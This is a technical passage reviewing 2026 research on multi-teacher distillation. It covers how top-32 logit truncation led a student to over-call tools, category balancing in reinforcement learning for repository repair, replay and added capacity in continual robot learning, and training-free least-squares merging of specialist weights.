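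Balanced token counts do not help if the loss leaves out a token that matters. In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) studied a nine-billion-parameter student with two teachers, one for calling software tools and one for answering directly. When the right response was a direct answer, the student called a tool 14.2% of the time. A model trained on recorded examples of both kinds did so only 4.9% of the time, but it made 75.5% of the calls it should have made, compared with 91.5% for the student.

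The problem did not show up in the average loss. Over whole answers, neither teacher consistently contributed more tokens or more loss. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Behavior Leverage Imbalance in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, and "leverage" describes the problem well, because a special token opens every tool call, and once the student has written it, the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

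To save bandwidth, each teacher returned only its 32 most likely tokens, and the loss compared teacher and student only on those. The tool teacher always ranked the token that opens a tool call first, so its examples pushed the student towards calling tools. The answering teacher gave that opening token an average probability of about 6 in 100 million. Its top 32 tokens held 99.99% of the probability but included the opening token for only 0.4% of prompts. The loss has no gradient for a token missing from the list, so the answering examples hardly ever pushed the student away from an unnecessary call. Lengthening the list to 256 tokens still left the opening token out for 47.8% of prompts.

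Shen and colleagues confirmed this explanation by adding the missing token, with its true probability, to the answering teacher's list. When they added it only at the first position of each answer, the student learned not to start with a tool call but made the call later, and the rate of unnecessary calls barely changed, at 13.5%. Adding it at every position reduced the rate to 3.7%. Adding a different token of similar probability changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

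The correction also reduced the share of required tool calls that the student made from 91.5% to 79.1%, even though the researchers had not changed the tool teacher's examples. The same weights control both decisions, so correcting one affected the other.

Plain behaviour cloning on recorded tokens does not have this fault, because its cross-entropy loss lowers the probability of every token except the recorded one. The fault can return when an engineer saves only each teacher's most likely tokens and renormalises over them. The engineer can avoid this by combining the teacher's top 32 tokens with the student's top 32. In this experiment the combined list averaged about 38 tokens on the answering examples and always included the opening token. It gave nearly the same gradient for that token as the full vocabulary.

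### Balancing categories within one field

Uneven learning also occurs among tasks that look alike. In *One to More, More to One*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to fix problems in software repositories. When they trained it by reinforcement learning on a mixed pool of 6,723 tasks, it got better at some categories of task and worse at others, but these changes were not visible in the overall score.

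Balancing the pool did not solve this. The researchers trained a second model on 516 tasks from each of three categories. Averaged over training, the weakest category gained 0.19 points, compared with 0.08 for the mixed pool, but the gap between its gain and the overall gain widened slightly. The balanced pool was less than a quarter of the size of the mixed one, so the test is better evidence about using less data well than about the effect of balance alone.

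They then trained a separate specialist for each category, alternating reinforcement learning with imitation of the specialist's own successful attempts. The three specialists supervised one student, which started from the original model. The researchers repeated the student's tasks from the two smaller categories until all three categories had 1,652. Repeated tasks give more varied training data here than in offline copying, because the student makes a new attempt each time instead of seeing the same recording again.

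| Model | Services, data and security | User-facing applications | Systems and tools | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed pool | 54.8% | 56.7% | 55.1% | 55.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, balanced pool | 54.5% | 57.1% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| Three specialists | 59.6% | 58.9% | 57.5% | 58.7% |
| Combined student | 58.1% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 58.0% |

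The 58.7% is the specialists' average, weighted by the number of tasks in each category. On that measure, the student kept about 89% of the specialists' gain. It kept 81% and 85% in two categories and reached 111% in the third, where its lead over the specialist was only half a point, well within the variation between repeated evaluations.

The comparison with the two joint models is less fair. After their first round of reinforcement learning, the specialists were still behind the mixed-pool model, and they overtook it only with further training that the joint models did not receive. Zhao and colleagues also used the benchmark in the table to choose the best versions of the specialists and joint models. On two other benchmarks, the student beat the original model by 4.6 and 3.9 points, so the improvement was not confined to the tasks used for selection.

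### Larger students and replay of old records

If a student is too small for its tasks, adding capacity should help more than balancing. Gao and colleagues saw a shortage of capacity even with a single subject when they fine-tuned two models on the same 93,733 mathematics solutions. The 1.7-billion-parameter model never scored above 7.1% on a competition test, and at least 69% of its answers ran to the length limit. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 31.3%, with 12.9% of its answers cut off. The models came from different generations of the Qwen family, so size may not explain the whole difference.

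A stronger teacher does not make up for a small student. Song and Zheng describe pretraining experiments in which, with the student's size and the amount of data fixed, improving the teacher helped the student up to a point and then made it worse. Training the student more changed which teacher was best.

Capacity and balance become harder to manage when teachers arrive one after another. Training only on the newest teacher's records is an extreme form of imbalance, because the earlier teachers' share of the loss falls to zero. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two remedies on 25 simulated manipulation tasks, which the student learned in five groups. One was replay, which mixes a small selection of old records into each new training set. The other added modules to the student as its existing ones became heavily used, with a router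 to choose which modules handled each input.

| Student | Final success rate | Change on earlier tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 26.1% | −55.3 |
| Extra modules only | 28.0% | −51.3 |
| Replay only | 57.2% | −11.0 |
| Both | 69.4% | +2.3 |

The last column compares success on earlier tasks at the end of training with success just after the student learned them. Extra capacity barely helped without old records, because nothing in the loss preserved the student's earlier skills. When the student replayed those records, the extra capacity added 12 points. Part of that gain came from freezing some of the network at certain stages, since the final success rate fell to 64.5% when the researchers left out either of the two kinds of freezing.

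The teachers averaged 81.6%, so the best student still lost some skill. It did better than separate students, one for each group of tasks, which averaged 62.8%. Sharing one network therefore seems to have helped more than it hurt here. The student learned continuous actions with a squared-error loss, so the figures may not hold for a student trained with cross-entropy.

Replay needed little storage. The researchers kept less than 10% of the recordings, chosen for variety, and in a smaller test about ten recordings out of 120 were enough to preserve most of the old skill. An engineer who still has the teachers' files and simulators can make new recordings, so replay is most useful when either is no longer available.

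### Combining specialists without training

Merging the specialists' weights takes little compute and gives the student a better start, as in the vision-language experiments by Chang and colleagues. A merged model can also be competitive by itself. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, adding up the three specialists' weight changes recovered 71.7% of the specialists' gain, twice as much as plain distillation but less than distillation with all three corrections.

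Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, argue that specialists that share a base model may need no further training at all. Their method takes each linear layer of the network separately. If W_i is specialist i's weight matrix for a layer and x is an input to that layer, the combined matrix W should give nearly the same output as each specialist does on that specialist's inputs:

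minimise Σᵢ E‖Wx − Wᵢx‖², with x drawn from specialist i's inputs.

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution,

W = (Σᵢ WᵢGᵢ) · (Σᵢ Gᵢ)⁻¹, where Gᵢ = E[xxᵀ].

The matrix Gᵢ records which input directions specialist i uses and how strongly. It is estimated from the inputs to every layer, recorded during one forward pass over each of the answers that the specialist generates for a few hundred problems.

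The solution has the same limits as the one-weight student. In a layer with a single input, specialist weights of 1 and −1 with average squared inputs of 9 and 1 again give a combined weight of 0.8. If the specialists use entirely separate input directions, the layer can reproduce both exactly. Interference depends on how much the specialists' inputs overlap.

Yang and colleagues combined a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist, each with seven billion parameters, in a few GPU-hours per specialist. Over seven benchmarks, the combined model averaged 61.1%, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist and 53.6% for the programming one. Each specialist's average includes benchmarks in the other's subject, which makes both averages easier to beat. Using the right specialist for each benchmark would give an average of 62.8%, and the base model averaged about 31.5%, so the combined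 model kept roughly 94% of the available gain.

Long records caused trouble here too, because a few of the mathematics specialist's answers fell into a loop and repeated themselves up to the length limit. These answers made up a much larger share of the tokens than of the answers, so they strongly influenced Gᵢ. With them included, the combined model did no better on a hard mathematics test than one made by adding the weight changes. Without them, it matched the specialist when both used the same number format. The test has only 30 problems, with four attempts at each. On three easier benchmarks, adding the weight changes did about as well.

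The baselines did not include a student trained by distillation, so the experiment does not rule out a gain from training. The two specialists also differed very little from their base model, with a typical weight changing by about one step of the 16-bit format that stored it. Merging may work less well for specialists that have changed more, as Liang and colleagues' had. A student that differs from its teachers in size or design still needs training.

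The possible saving is also modest relative to the total cost. In one comparison that Song and Zheng review, combining the specialists by on-policy distillation added 14% to 19% to the cost of training them, so removing that stage would have cut the total by at most about a sixth.
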